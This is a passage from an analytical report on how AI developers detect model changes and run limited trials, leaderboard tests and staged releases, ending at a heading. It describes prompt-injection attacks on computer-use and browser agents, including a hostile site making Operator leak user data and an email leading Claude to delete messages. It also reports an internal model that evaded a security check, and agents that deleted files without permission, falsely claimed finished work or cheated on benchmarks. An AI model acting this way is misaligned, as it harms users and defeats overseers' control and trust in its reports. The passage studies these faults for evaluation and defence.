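The method needs no special access, only text from the model and a reference to compare it with. For an open model, anyone with enough hardware can produce the reference by running the published weights. For Claude or ChatGPT, outsiders have to use the service's own earlier answers, so they can detect only changes made after they began collecting. A weekly test at the 5% level would raise two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changed. A second test on new answers is an easy way to check an alarm.

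### Reading the token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the reply, usually as logarithms. These give a tester far more information than the reply alone. If an update raises the probability of one token from 30% to 31%, a tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 33,000 replies from each version to detect the change, by the standard sample-size formula. If the API returns the probability, the tester needs only enough requests to average out the noise in the service.

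*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to monitor models for changes. The tester sends the service a single arbitrary token, records the probabilities for the next one, and later checks whether they have moved by more than their normal variation. In the paper's experiments, this detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, a single small adjustment of the weights. It costs almost nothing, so an outside group could monitor many models continuously. According to the paper, hardly anyone does this because earlier methods cost too much. The method works only where the provider shows the probabilities, and many don't.

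*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to make monitoring cheap by examining only the first token of each reply, and includes experiments on live services. The monitor gathers a baseline, then repeats a low-cost check for as long as needed. The method is meant to detect many kinds of change, including fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning, lower numerical precision and a new system prompt.

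Testers who can see only the chosen token should look for prompts on which the model is almost undecided, because they can then detect a change with far fewer replies. Suppose an update adds 0.28 to the top token's logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability. If the top two tokens are tied at 50% each, the update raises the first to 57%, and about 800 replies from each version are enough to detect the change. If the top token already has a probability of 99%, the same update raises it only to 99.2%, and testers need about 23,000 replies from each version.

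Those questions also produce the most false alarms. In the experiments by Wu and Xu, running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 shifted the most affected token score by 0.28 on average. Using a different implementation of attention, the part of the model that relates words in a text to each other, changed the top token on 8.0% of questions in a common 16-bit format, although the two implementations agreed almost exactly in 32-bit. A change in server load can therefore look like a model update. Testers can account for this by collecting the baseline at different hours and on different days, so that it includes the ordinary effects of load.

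Even a perfect one-token check can show that something changed but not whether the answers got worse. A provider's move to new chips may trigger it without any user noticing a difference. Monitoring probabilities works best as an inexpensive way for a deployer to decide when to run slower tests of quality.

### When complaints are right

User complaints helped expose most of Claude's faults, the flattery in GPT-4o and the problems with Codex. Developers who dismissed such complaints have often been wrong.

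But people also complain when nothing has changed. Late in 2023 many users said that GPT-4 had become lazy, leaving tasks unfinished or telling them to do the work themselves. OpenAI replied in December that it had not updated the model since November 11. It accepted that the behaviour was real, and in January it released a new version intended to reduce it. Many users were probably wrong about when the problem began, because people notice unfinished answers more once they hear that a model is lazy.

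Chance alone produces many sincere complaints. Suppose an assistant fails on 10% of tasks and a person gives it 20 a week. That person will see two failures in an average week, but five or more in about 4% of weeks. Among a million such users, about 43,000 will have five or more failures in any given week, and many of them will reasonably think that something has happened to the model. The number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of a change by itself. A sudden rise above the usual level is stronger evidence, and Anthropic overlooked such a spike on August 29, 2025.

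A specific symptom is better evidence than a general impression. Thai characters in an English answer, or a tool that forgets why it made an edit, give engineers a fault to look for, while "it feels dumber" could have almost any cause. The evidence is also stronger if several people date the start of the problem to the same day before reading each other's posts. A gradual decline over one long project more likely comes from the project itself, because the code has grown or the conversations have become longer.

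Someone who has saved old prompts and answers can run a blind test. They can run the same prompts in new conversations, with the same settings and memory off, then ask a friend to shuffle the old and new answers and hide the dates. If they were only guessing, they would prefer the old answer in at least nine of ten pairs about once in 100 attempts. Eight or more of ten is weaker evidence, since guessing would produce it about once in 18 attempts. They should choose the prompts in advance, because picking the ones that gave the best old answers would make the new answers likely to look worse even if the model hadn't changed.

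A company with API access can send the same prompts to the alias and to an old snapshot as a control. If only the alias gets worse, the provider has probably moved it to a new version. If both get worse at once, the likely causes are the serving software or something in the company's own prompts and documents. If neither gets worse, the tasks have probably become harder, or people's expectations have risen.

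Chishti and colleagues point out that providers seldom give version identifiers, so users can't tell whether a change in a model's answers comes from new weights, new safety rules, new servers or ordinary randomness. Showing the exact model version and system prompt with every answer would quickly settle many disputes about whether a model has changed.

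## What do limited trials of voice, computer-use and agent features teach?

Limited trials mostly teach developers how people use a new feature and how often its safeguards get in the way. They have been less useful for finding serious faults. In the best-documented cases since 2024, employees and professional attackers found most of the faults that developers have described, often before any customer had access.

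A voice mode or an agent is harder to release in steps than a retrained chatbot, because at first it has no old version to serve as a control. Some of its failures are also new, so nobody has written tests for them. An agent can do things that a rollback won't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting an email. Starting with a few users limits that damage. It also lets the developer adjust the safeguards using real requests, which matters because a filter strict enough to stop every attack may also block much ordinary work.

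### ChatGPT's advanced voice mode

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice mode for ChatGPT built on GPT-4o, which takes in and produces sound directly. On July 30 it opened an alpha to a small group of paying Plus subscribers. Axios (2024) reported that OpenAI would add more people over the following weeks and hoped to reach all subscribers by the autumn. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice features launching today* reported that the company did not say how many people it had let in, and VentureBeat noted that it was unclear how OpenAI was choosing them. In a post quoted by Digital Trends (2024), Sam Altman said the aim was to gather feedback and expand based on what the company learned.

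OpenAI had already found the mode's best-known fault. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published nine days into the alpha, credits the company's findings to its own tests and to more than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages. The red teamers tested successive versions from early March to late June. In the first phase, ten people had single exchanges with an unfinished model through an internal tool. In the last phase, 65 people held live conversations in the iPhone app, as customers would.

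During testing, the model occasionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it. The Decoder describes a case in which it shouted "No!" and carried on in a voice like the user's. A text chatbot can't fail this way, and a model that copies voices could help with fraud. OpenAI trained the model to use a few preset voices, recorded with actors, and added a classifier that stops the conversation if the voice departs from the chosen one. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure.

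The classifier also stopped some conversations wrongly. In the tests, 96% of its stops were correct in English and 95% in other languages. If half of the test clips had the wrong voice, 96% would mean that it wrongly stopped about 4% of the normal clips. Nearly every stop in ordinary use would then be a false alarm, because imitation is rare there. OpenAI accepted that the safeguard might disconnect non-English conversations more often than necessary. An alpha is a good way to measure false alarms, because ordinary speakers trigger them without anyone attacking the system.

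Testing voice features in real rooms also matters. Much of OpenAI's automated testing turned written prompts into synthetic speech, which may not represent background noise or people talking over each other. Testers saw anecdotal signs that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards. OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing during the alpha, to avoid reproducing copyrighted music.

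Some early testers used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that it needed more varied users and longer studies to understand this. An alpha test among paying subscribers could make the users somewhat more varied, but it would not add much time for study.

The successors to this mode came out in July 2026 as the default voice models for paying and free users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). Voice was a familiar product by then, which is a reason to release faster. But the new models can listen while they speak, so users can interrupt them more naturally, and interruptions were among the things that seemed to weaken the safeguards in 2024.

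### Computer use and Operator

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. Developers could opt in to the public beta. Anthropic argued in *Developing a computer use model* that an early release would let it start dealing with safety problems while its models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks on which people usually score 70–75%. The argument is reasonable, though a weak agent also reveals less about what a strong one will do.

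Anthropic's staff found the first faults while recording demonstrations. Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage, and in another session it abandoned a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Before the release, safety staff had also identified the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document for the model to follow. Willison later wrote that the beta fell to such an attack "at the first hurdle".

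Anthropic used classifiers to flag abuse and, as US elections approached, monitored election-related requests. It invited developers to send feedback through a form. In later documentation, Anthropic said it had trained the model to resist hidden instructions and now ran classifiers on users' prompts to flag those instructions. It still advised developers to have a person confirm anything with real consequences.

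OpenAI's equivalent, Operator, could use its own web browser and was released as a research preview to American subscribers to the Pro plan (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). According to a passage that Willison quotes, the model recognised all but one of the hidden instructions in one early internal red-teaming session. A security researcher then paid $200 for a month of Pro and attacked it. The researcher's account, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, shows that a hostile website could make the agent leak a user's data.

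This is the clearest case of a trial participant finding a serious fault, which they did by behaving unlike an ordinary participant. A single success can't show how often such attacks would work, but it shows that one good internal session had proved little. In July 2025 OpenAI made Operator part of ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safeguards expanded on those of the preview.

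### Anthropic's browser pilot

Anthropic has published more figures on its browser agent than any other developer has on a comparable trial. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a pilot in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to the expensive Max plan, drawn from a waitlist. The company wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. By default, Claude asked permission before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from sites with financial services, adult content or pirated content.

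Before the pilot, Anthropic's red team ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, with Claude taking most steps without asking for approval. Without special safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them. New safeguards reduced the rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, they reduced it from 35.7% to 0%.

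Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents should be released without complete protection. He is right about a general release, but his objection is weaker for a pilot in which 1,000 informed people kept the approval step on. Even so, people who approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading what they approve.

In November 2025 Anthropic moved the extension from research preview to beta and opened it to everyone on the Max plan. The company had built a stronger test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

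| Model | No added safeguards | Safeguards from the pilot's launch | Safeguards of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

In August the safeguards had halved the attack success rate on the prepared cases. Against the adaptive attacker, the launch safeguards reduced the success rate by less than a quarter for every model. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but defences often appear strongest against the attacks their builders anticipated. Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk.

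The same thing happened in 2026, when the extension became available on every paid plan. By then no attack in the original test succeeded against the newest models, even without the extra safeguards, so Anthropic retired that test. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results on a harder test built from professional red teamers' attacks. Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, while Opus 5 failed 3.8% of the time without added safeguards. With them, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Readers therefore learn little from an attack success rate unless the developer also describes the attacks.

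All of these figures come from staged attacks, and a pilot of 1,000 people could hardly have replaced those tests. If each person's agent opened 50 pages a day for a month, the pilot would cover 1.5 million pages. If one page in 100,000 carried an attack, the agents would meet 15 attacks. The chance that none succeeded would be about one in six at a success rate of 11.2%, and about four in five at 1.4%, so the developer could not tell from a month without an incident which defence it had. The real number of attacks would probably be lower, because criminals have little reason to target a tool that 1,000 people use.

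The same pilot would measure false alarms well. If a filter wrongly blocked one page in 1,000, users would run into about 1,500 false alarms. A small trial is therefore much better at exposing safeguards that are too strict than ones that are too weak.

Anthropic learns from live attacks by adding successful new ones to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards. The library combines attacks from automated systems, outside red teamers and the monitoring of real use, but Anthropic doesn't say how many came from each, so outsiders can't tell what the pilot users contributed. Monitoring also reduces those users' privacy. According to Anthropic's help page, the automatic safety check on Claude's actions can access the latest screenshot, and the company can keep a copy.

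### Staff as the first users

Employees usually get an agent before customers do, so the company can watch them closely, withdraw the tool at once and ask them what happened. Before the Chrome pilot, Anthropic's staff used early versions to manage calendars, draft emails and file expense reports.

The strongest evidence for staff use as a test comes from OpenAI's long-running model. The company paused internal use after the model acted against instructions. In one case, the model got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

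Before OpenAI restored limited access, it replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. Rating that miss low-severity overstates how well the safeguards worked, because the timeout was luck. The replay was also only a rough check, because the model does not always repeat what it did before.

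The new monitor can pause a session and prompt the employee to decide whether to continue. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious, then reduced needless interruptions as staff used it. In the first several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

Here a restricted group did reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for, because the employees gave the model long, real tasks. But employees of an AI company are unusual users. They know the tool's weaknesses, and if it damages something they can talk in person to the people who built it, which a shop owner who connects an agent to her accounts can't do.

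### The agent previews of 2026

The newest trials involve agents that keep working when the user is away, such as Claude Duet, which Anthropic announced on October 21, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* describes a waitlist open to American subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, with invitations going out in waves. Anthropic's researchers had already used it to manage to-do lists, build apps and schedule interviews.

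Duet can read a person's email and calendar and act through thousands of other services. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Anthropic designed it to ask before it sends a message, pays, signs a document or deletes anything. It can't trade securities or move money between accounts, even with the user's approval. These limits on irreversible actions are sensible, but they mean the preview will produce no evidence about how the agent would handle them. Anthropic acknowledged that Duet can misjudge urgency or misread context.

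The company also added a classifier and a safety prompt that check each message for sensitive information such as card numbers. According to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), it said at launch that more safety information would follow soon. The first testers therefore had to decide whether to connect their email without that information.

Other companies use subscription plans as stages. OpenAI (2026) added a section on dots, its competing agents, to GPT-6 Astra's system card on September 29. By November 20 it was testing dots on the $20-a-month Plus plan, as Dent reported in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). That month Perplexity, an AI search company, opened a research preview of its Teammates agents to individual subscribers on its Max plan. The preview excluded Pro users and, by default, business customers, according to Sugue (2026) in *Perplexity launches Teammates AI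 agents for Max users*.

The Russian company Yandex is testing an agent that can phone people, book restaurant tables and make doctor's appointments. In late November it was adding users who paid for an extra option, and it still planned a full launch in December, according to the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *Некоторые пользователи получили доступ к ИИ-агенту "Яндекса"* (2026). That schedule leaves little time to act on what the testers find.

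Limiting a trial to certain subscription plans is a convenient way to keep the group small, and the subscriptions help pay for the computing. But being able to afford a plan doesn't mean that someone understands the risks.

### How volunteers differ from later users

Volunteers in limited trials are usually more skilled and more forgiving of faults than later users, and they are rarely hostile. Each of these differences can make a feature seem to work better in the trial than it does after release.

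A trial can underestimate accidents if its users are more skilled than the eventual users. In a hypothetical example, 0.2% of experienced users and 2% of novices approve a harmful action in their first month. If 95% of the trial group is experienced, the average is 0.29%. If 80% of the eventual users are novices, it rises to 1.64%, nearly six times as high, though the agent hasn't changed. A developer that records users' experience can correct for the mix, but only if the trial includes enough novices. A trial of 1,000 people with this mix would include 50 novices, and if none of them had an accident, the developer could rule out only rates above 6%. Deliberately recruiting several hundred novices would be better.

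People who join a waitlist expect faults, so they may work around an annoyance without reporting it, even if it would make other users give up. Those who dislike the feature most may stop using it and stop giving feedback. The developer can recover some of this missing feedback by contacting the testers who left.

Anthropic was right to exclude people with sensitive set-ups from its pilot, but this makes a successful pilot weak evidence about uses such as a receptionist connecting the agent to a clinic's patient records. Anthropic could study such uses with simulated offices and paid testers before allowing them.

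A developer that invites people in waves can improve the trial with little extra effort by drawing each wave at random from the waitlist, which makes the people still waiting a fair control group. Since both groups volunteered, comparing how many in each lost files or had trouble with an account, for example, would measure the agent's effect on people who volunteer. The result still wouldn't apply to people who never signed up.

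Limited trials usually lack hostile testers, but this is the easiest gap to fill because a developer can pay people to attack the system. Operator's preview had at least one unpaid hostile tester, and a company will probably get more reports from such testers if it publishes a way to submit them.

### The opt-in alpha and the merged ChatGPT

In 2025, after the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised an opt-in alpha only "in some cases", so outsiders can't say that any single update released without one broke the promise. The dots test isn't a clear example of the promised alpha, because it tests a new product and the promise was about model behavior.

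OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes in December 2026. In November, it began a trial with a small group of Pro subscribers and invited feedback, according to TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*. One tester wrote that they "got" the merged version on their account, which suggests that OpenAI chose the accounts. If so, this was a small staged rollout to users who hadn't opted in.

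Many of the comments were hostile. Testers complained that ChatGPT had lost its personality and kept offering them options during casual conversation. Other users objected that chatting would now draw on the same usage allowance as work such as writing code, although Instant, the quickest mode, won't count towards it. TechRadar's writer, whose own account didn't have the change yet, struggled to find a tester who was happy with it.

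Posts like these can't show what share of the group disliked the change, but the complaints are specific enough to act on. They may also understate the problem. Pro subscribers probably use ChatGPT for work more than others do, and people on cheaper plans are likely to feel a shared limit more because their allowances are smaller.

Complaints about lost personality are harder to interpret, because the warmth people miss may include some of the flattery OpenAI has been trying to remove. The company could check by asking both versions the same personal questions and scoring flattery and friendliness separately. Testers can currently get something like the old Chat by choosing "Latest" in the list of models, but TechRadar could not say whether that option would last.

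## What do codenamed models on public leaderboards test?

Codenamed models mostly test whether people prefer a candidate's answers to those of other models in short exchanges. They are unreleased models that developers put on public websites under invented names. On the best-known site, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), visitors vote on pairs of unlabelled answers and the developer receives a rating. Unlike the agent and voice trials, which admitted chosen subscribers, Arena lets anyone vote, and voters don't know whose model they are judging.

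### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks one or declares a tie. The site then shows the names, and later votes on the same pair don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. After each vote the site draws two new models, even if the visitor continues the same chat.

Counting wins would favour models that faced weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that estimates strength from who beat whom. The formula predicts that a model leading another by *d* points will win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between them, excluding ties. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%. The formula can compare two models that have never met because it links them through shared opponents. It assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample of how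 the model performs.

Arena filters votes before it ranks models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 Arena strengthened a filter for chats in which people tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4% of votes) and another that limits repeats of the most common prompts (about 10%). In September it began discarding votes from people whose choices looked arbitrary. It can also add terms to its ranking formula to account for things that sway voters, such as an answer's style.

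### What developers send in and get back

To test an unreleased model, a developer gives Arena access to it, and Arena lists it under a codename. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared as "summit" and Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as "Nano Banana", according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules for these tests. Arena runs the model until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then shares the results privately with the developer and removes the model. A developer may test several variants at once and release whichever it chooses.

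Arena also gives the developer conversation data, after using software to remove personal details. The data can help improve a model, but as with thumbs-up ratings, a developer that trains on it can't treat its next Arena score as an independent check.

Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories, so some of the companies it ranks are probably its customers.

### Choosing the best of many variants

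*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest outside audit of Arena. It combines about 2 million battles, most of them from public data, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also scraped about 5,800 battles in early 2025 and used them to count unreleased models. They found 27 variants from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images.

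Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had asked Arena why its model appeared so rarely. That is a reason for some caution, but Arena did not dispute the count for Meta in its reply.

Singh and colleagues object mainly that a developer can test many variants privately and publish only the highest score. The top variant may be better than the others, or it may have scored highest by chance. If ten equally good variants each had a true score of 1,200, and their measured scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 15 points, the highest measured score would average about 1,223.

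- The chance that one variant's error is below *x* standard errors is Φ(*x*), the normal distribution's cumulative probability.
- The chance that all ten are below *x* is Φ(*x*)¹⁰.
- The average of the highest of the ten, from that distribution, is 1.54 standard errors.
- So the best score is on average 1.54 × 15, or about 23 points too high.

The average excess is about 8 points with two variants and about 30 points with 27. A model with a 23-point lead wins only about 53% of votes, but on a crowded leaderboard that lead can move it up several places.

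The excess shrinks as the number of votes grows. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so a standard error of 15 points corresponds to about 540 votes. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of ten equal variants would score about 17 points too high.

Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. If the ten variants' true scores also have a standard deviation of 15 points, the winner will score about 33 points above the group's average, and about half of that lead will be real. Private testing therefore helps a developer pick a better model but exaggerates how much better it is. A developer choosing between candidate updates should collect fresh votes on the winner before trusting its score.

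Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Given the published error margins, a gap that large between identical models would occur about one time in four. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 35, so the variants probably differed.

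### Arena's reply

Arena published a reply that accepts some of the criticism and rejects the rest. The table sets out each point.

| Point | Singh and colleagues | Arena | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost from private testing | About 100 points in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive | Both accept some boost; they dispute its size |
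| Identical models, different scores | 17 points apart | Within the normal margin of error | Arena is right, but a developer can still publish the luckier score |
| Access to private testing | An unstated policy favoured a few companies | Public policy since March 2024, open to all; Cohere tested nine models | Disputed; Arena agreed to say explicitly that developers may test several variants |
| Open models' share of data | 8.9% for fully open models, 29.7% for those with only open weights | 40.9% for open models | Mostly a matter of definition: the two shares add up to 38.6% |
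| Unequal sampling | Up to 34% of a day's battles for an OpenAI or Google model, at most 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka | It shows the best models more often to improve the experience | Agreed as fact; disputed as fair |
| Removed models | Arena silently retired 205 of 243, against 47 officially listed | It will mark retired models clearly | Largely agreed; Arena now keeps a public list |
| Training on Arena data | Raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9% | ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes | Unresolved for the live leaderboard |

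The two sides disagree less on the main dispute than they seem to. The simulation is weak evidence because its result depends on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. The paper's figures for it are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. But Arena's figure is close to the result of the arithmetic above. With 50 equal variants and 3,000 votes each, the best score would be about 14 points too high.

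Fresh votes shrink the excess, as Arena says. If the early votes stay in the count, a 23-point excess falls to about 12 once the model has collected as many fresh votes as early ones, and to about 2 once it has nine times as many. But people pay most attention to a score at launch, when it includes few fresh votes.

Arena has since changed several rules. In its reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In September 2025 it introduced a broader rule, under which it marks the score of any publicly released model it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes arrive, without specifying a number. In July 2025 it also began giving less weight to battles involving models that appear often, to reduce distortion from unequal sampling.

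Arena has not adopted the two proposals by Singh and colleagues that would deal with the problem directly: publishing every variant's score, with no option to withdraw, and limiting each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Under the rules in force in October 2026, developers could still withdraw an unreleased model and keep its result private. On November 22, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) showed two Gemini models with the "preliminary" tag among its top 15. Readers can't tell from the tag how many variants Google tested.

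### Llama 4 Maverick

Fresh votes can't correct a score if the developer releases a different model from the one people voted on. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena, labelled "Experimental", differed from the one whose weights Meta published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had customised its entry "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version to the site.

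The episode is also evidence about what voters reward, since Meta built a variant specifically to please them and chose not to release it as its main product. Meta's private scores aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from this tuning and how much from choosing among 27 variants.

Arena has tightened its rules for developers that want a score at launch through early access. They must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release, and release it within two weeks. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test that version.

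The model tested can still differ in smaller ways from the one customers use. On the November 2026 Coding Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,380 at its "max" reasoning setting and 1,315 at "high", so a customer on a lower default gets a weaker model than the one that earned the headline score. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a developer choose the system prompt for a public model on the site, but Arena had removed the sentence allowing this by October. A model can also change after its release, as Anthropic's Fable 5 did when the company lifted its hidden limits. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, without giving a reason in its log.

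### Which faults voters can find

Blind votes can reveal a good deal about style and some differences in ability, and they also expose obvious mistakes. But the voters are volunteers, so their prompts may not be typical. Arena describes them as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users.

The ratings are also too coarse to detect the effect of most updates. With 1,000 votes each for the old and new versions, a developer needs a difference of about 43 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which means one version would win about 56% of votes between the two. Rare faults barely change the rating. If an update spoils one answer in 100 so badly that it loses every such vote, its win rate against an equally good model falls from 50% to 49.5%, and its rating falls by about 3.5 points. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking was rare enough that 1,000 answers would most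 likely contain no case of it.

There is little direct evidence on whether leaderboard testing detects sycophancy, and most of the indirect evidence is discouraging. Arena's blind vote records only which answer people prefer, so a sycophantic update might score higher, just as HH gained approval in OpenAI's A/B test.

Voters are also poorly placed to detect dishonest work, because they judge the finished answer and could not see that a model had copied it. The non-profit Center for AI Safety built CheatBench to measure how often models take shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating probabilities from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

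Arena also tests little of how models handle long conversations, because it draws new models after each vote. This gap has narrowed a little since March 2026, when Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random models. It has counted these votes since May 12. The battles include the earlier conversation and tend to involve longer and harder requests, but the new models write only the next reply, as with shadow traffic. Arena also found that voters favoured models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies, and it now corrects for this.

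Arena's newer leaderboards for agents are better suited to finding such faults. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, randomly assigns a model to each session and measures outcomes such as whether the user approves the result, complains or has to correct the agent. In one week, about a third of sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens for the model to read. Arena reports that agents in these sessions sometimes present incomplete work as complete, and that when they push back against a user, they usually give way under further pressure. A vote on a single answer would probably miss both faults.

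Some of Arena's measures reward pleasing the user. Its original "steerability" score counted a correction as successful if the user accepted the model's fix, so a model could score as well by giving in to a mistaken correction as by accepting a sound one. In September 2026 Arena changed the score to credit models that need fewer corrections, but this doesn't solve the problem.

On October 8 Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of finished work. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they hadn't. Grok 4.7 was among the best scorers, which seems inconsistent with CheatBench's figure for Grok. The two benchmarks may have used different versions, and CheatBench tests for shortcuts that may be rare in ordinary users' tasks.

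These results show that public sessions can reveal safety faults if somebody measures them, but not that a codenamed trial has ever stopped a bad release. No developer seems to have described such a case.

### Unnamed models on API marketplaces

Developers can see how a model handles longer, more realistic work by offering it free on an API marketplace. OpenRouter, which lets programmers use many companies' models through one service, lists "stealth models" that are free for a limited time and whose makers are not named. OpenRouter later disclosed that Polaris Alpha, listed in November 2025, was an early snapshot of GPT-5.1 with reasoning effort set to minimal. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) identifies the model of that name, listed on August 20, as GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai.

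Programmers connect these models to their own coding tools, so the developer can see long sessions, failed tool calls and heavy load. But the developer has no controlled comparison, because users aren't assigned at random and many come for the free access.

Early public verdicts can also mislead. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that developer Ben Davis tested Ox Alpha on ten tasks from a coding benchmark. It scored above 80%, compared with 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but he warned that ten tasks were too few. On the full set, Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at a middle setting.

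OpenRouter has changed what it tells users about logging. Its notice for Polaris Alpha said that the provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model. For Ox Alpha, it said that the provider kept them but did not use them for training. OpenRouter's *Stealth* page gives a similar notice for Crouton Alpha, which was listed on November 3, 2026, and whose maker was still anonymous that month.

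The terms have not always matched these notices. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found that OpenRouter first mentioned a separate agreement for stealth models on July 7. SiliconANGLE reported in August that the broader terms allowed training, although Ox Alpha's page ruled it out. OpenCode, a coding tool that offered the same model, advertised that the unnamed provider kept nothing.

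OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), updated on September 14, describes users' content as given in exchange for free access, and allows a developer to train on that content only if the model's listing says so. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a coded identifier and bars users from submitting health or financial information.

Users of an anonymous model still can't check where their data go. While Ox Alpha was anonymous, one programmer's fingerprinting tool matched it to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of nine tests, but he cautioned that this proved only shared infrastructure. Z.ai has been on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, since January 2025 under its former name, Zhipu AI. A company with a rule against sending code to Z.ai could not have known that using Ox Alpha would break that rule.

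## When is access staged to control who has a capability?

When a model could be dangerous in the wrong hands, developers choose its users by who they are and what they want it for. Ox Alpha's maker, by contrast, released it anonymously to programmers it hadn't chosen. If a model is very good at breaking into computers, for example, the developer may restrict it so that defenders can use it before attackers have anything as good. Unlike a canary release, this restricted stage may never end in general availability.

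In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to models because of their hacking abilities, and the US government had a say in who could use some of them.

| Model | Limited phase began | Who had access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | About 50 organisations; about 150 more invited from June 2 | Anthropic kept the Mythos line restricted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | A few of the same organisations | Off from June 12; back for some US organisations after June 26 |
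| Claude Fable 5 | None; public on June 9 | Everyone, with most cyber work blocked | Off from June 12 to July 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | About 20 customers | Public release on July 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Vetted business users, then paying ChatGPT users | Wide release, with the strongest cyber functions blocked |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | No outside users | OpenAI shelved the planned October release |

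### Claude Mythos Preview

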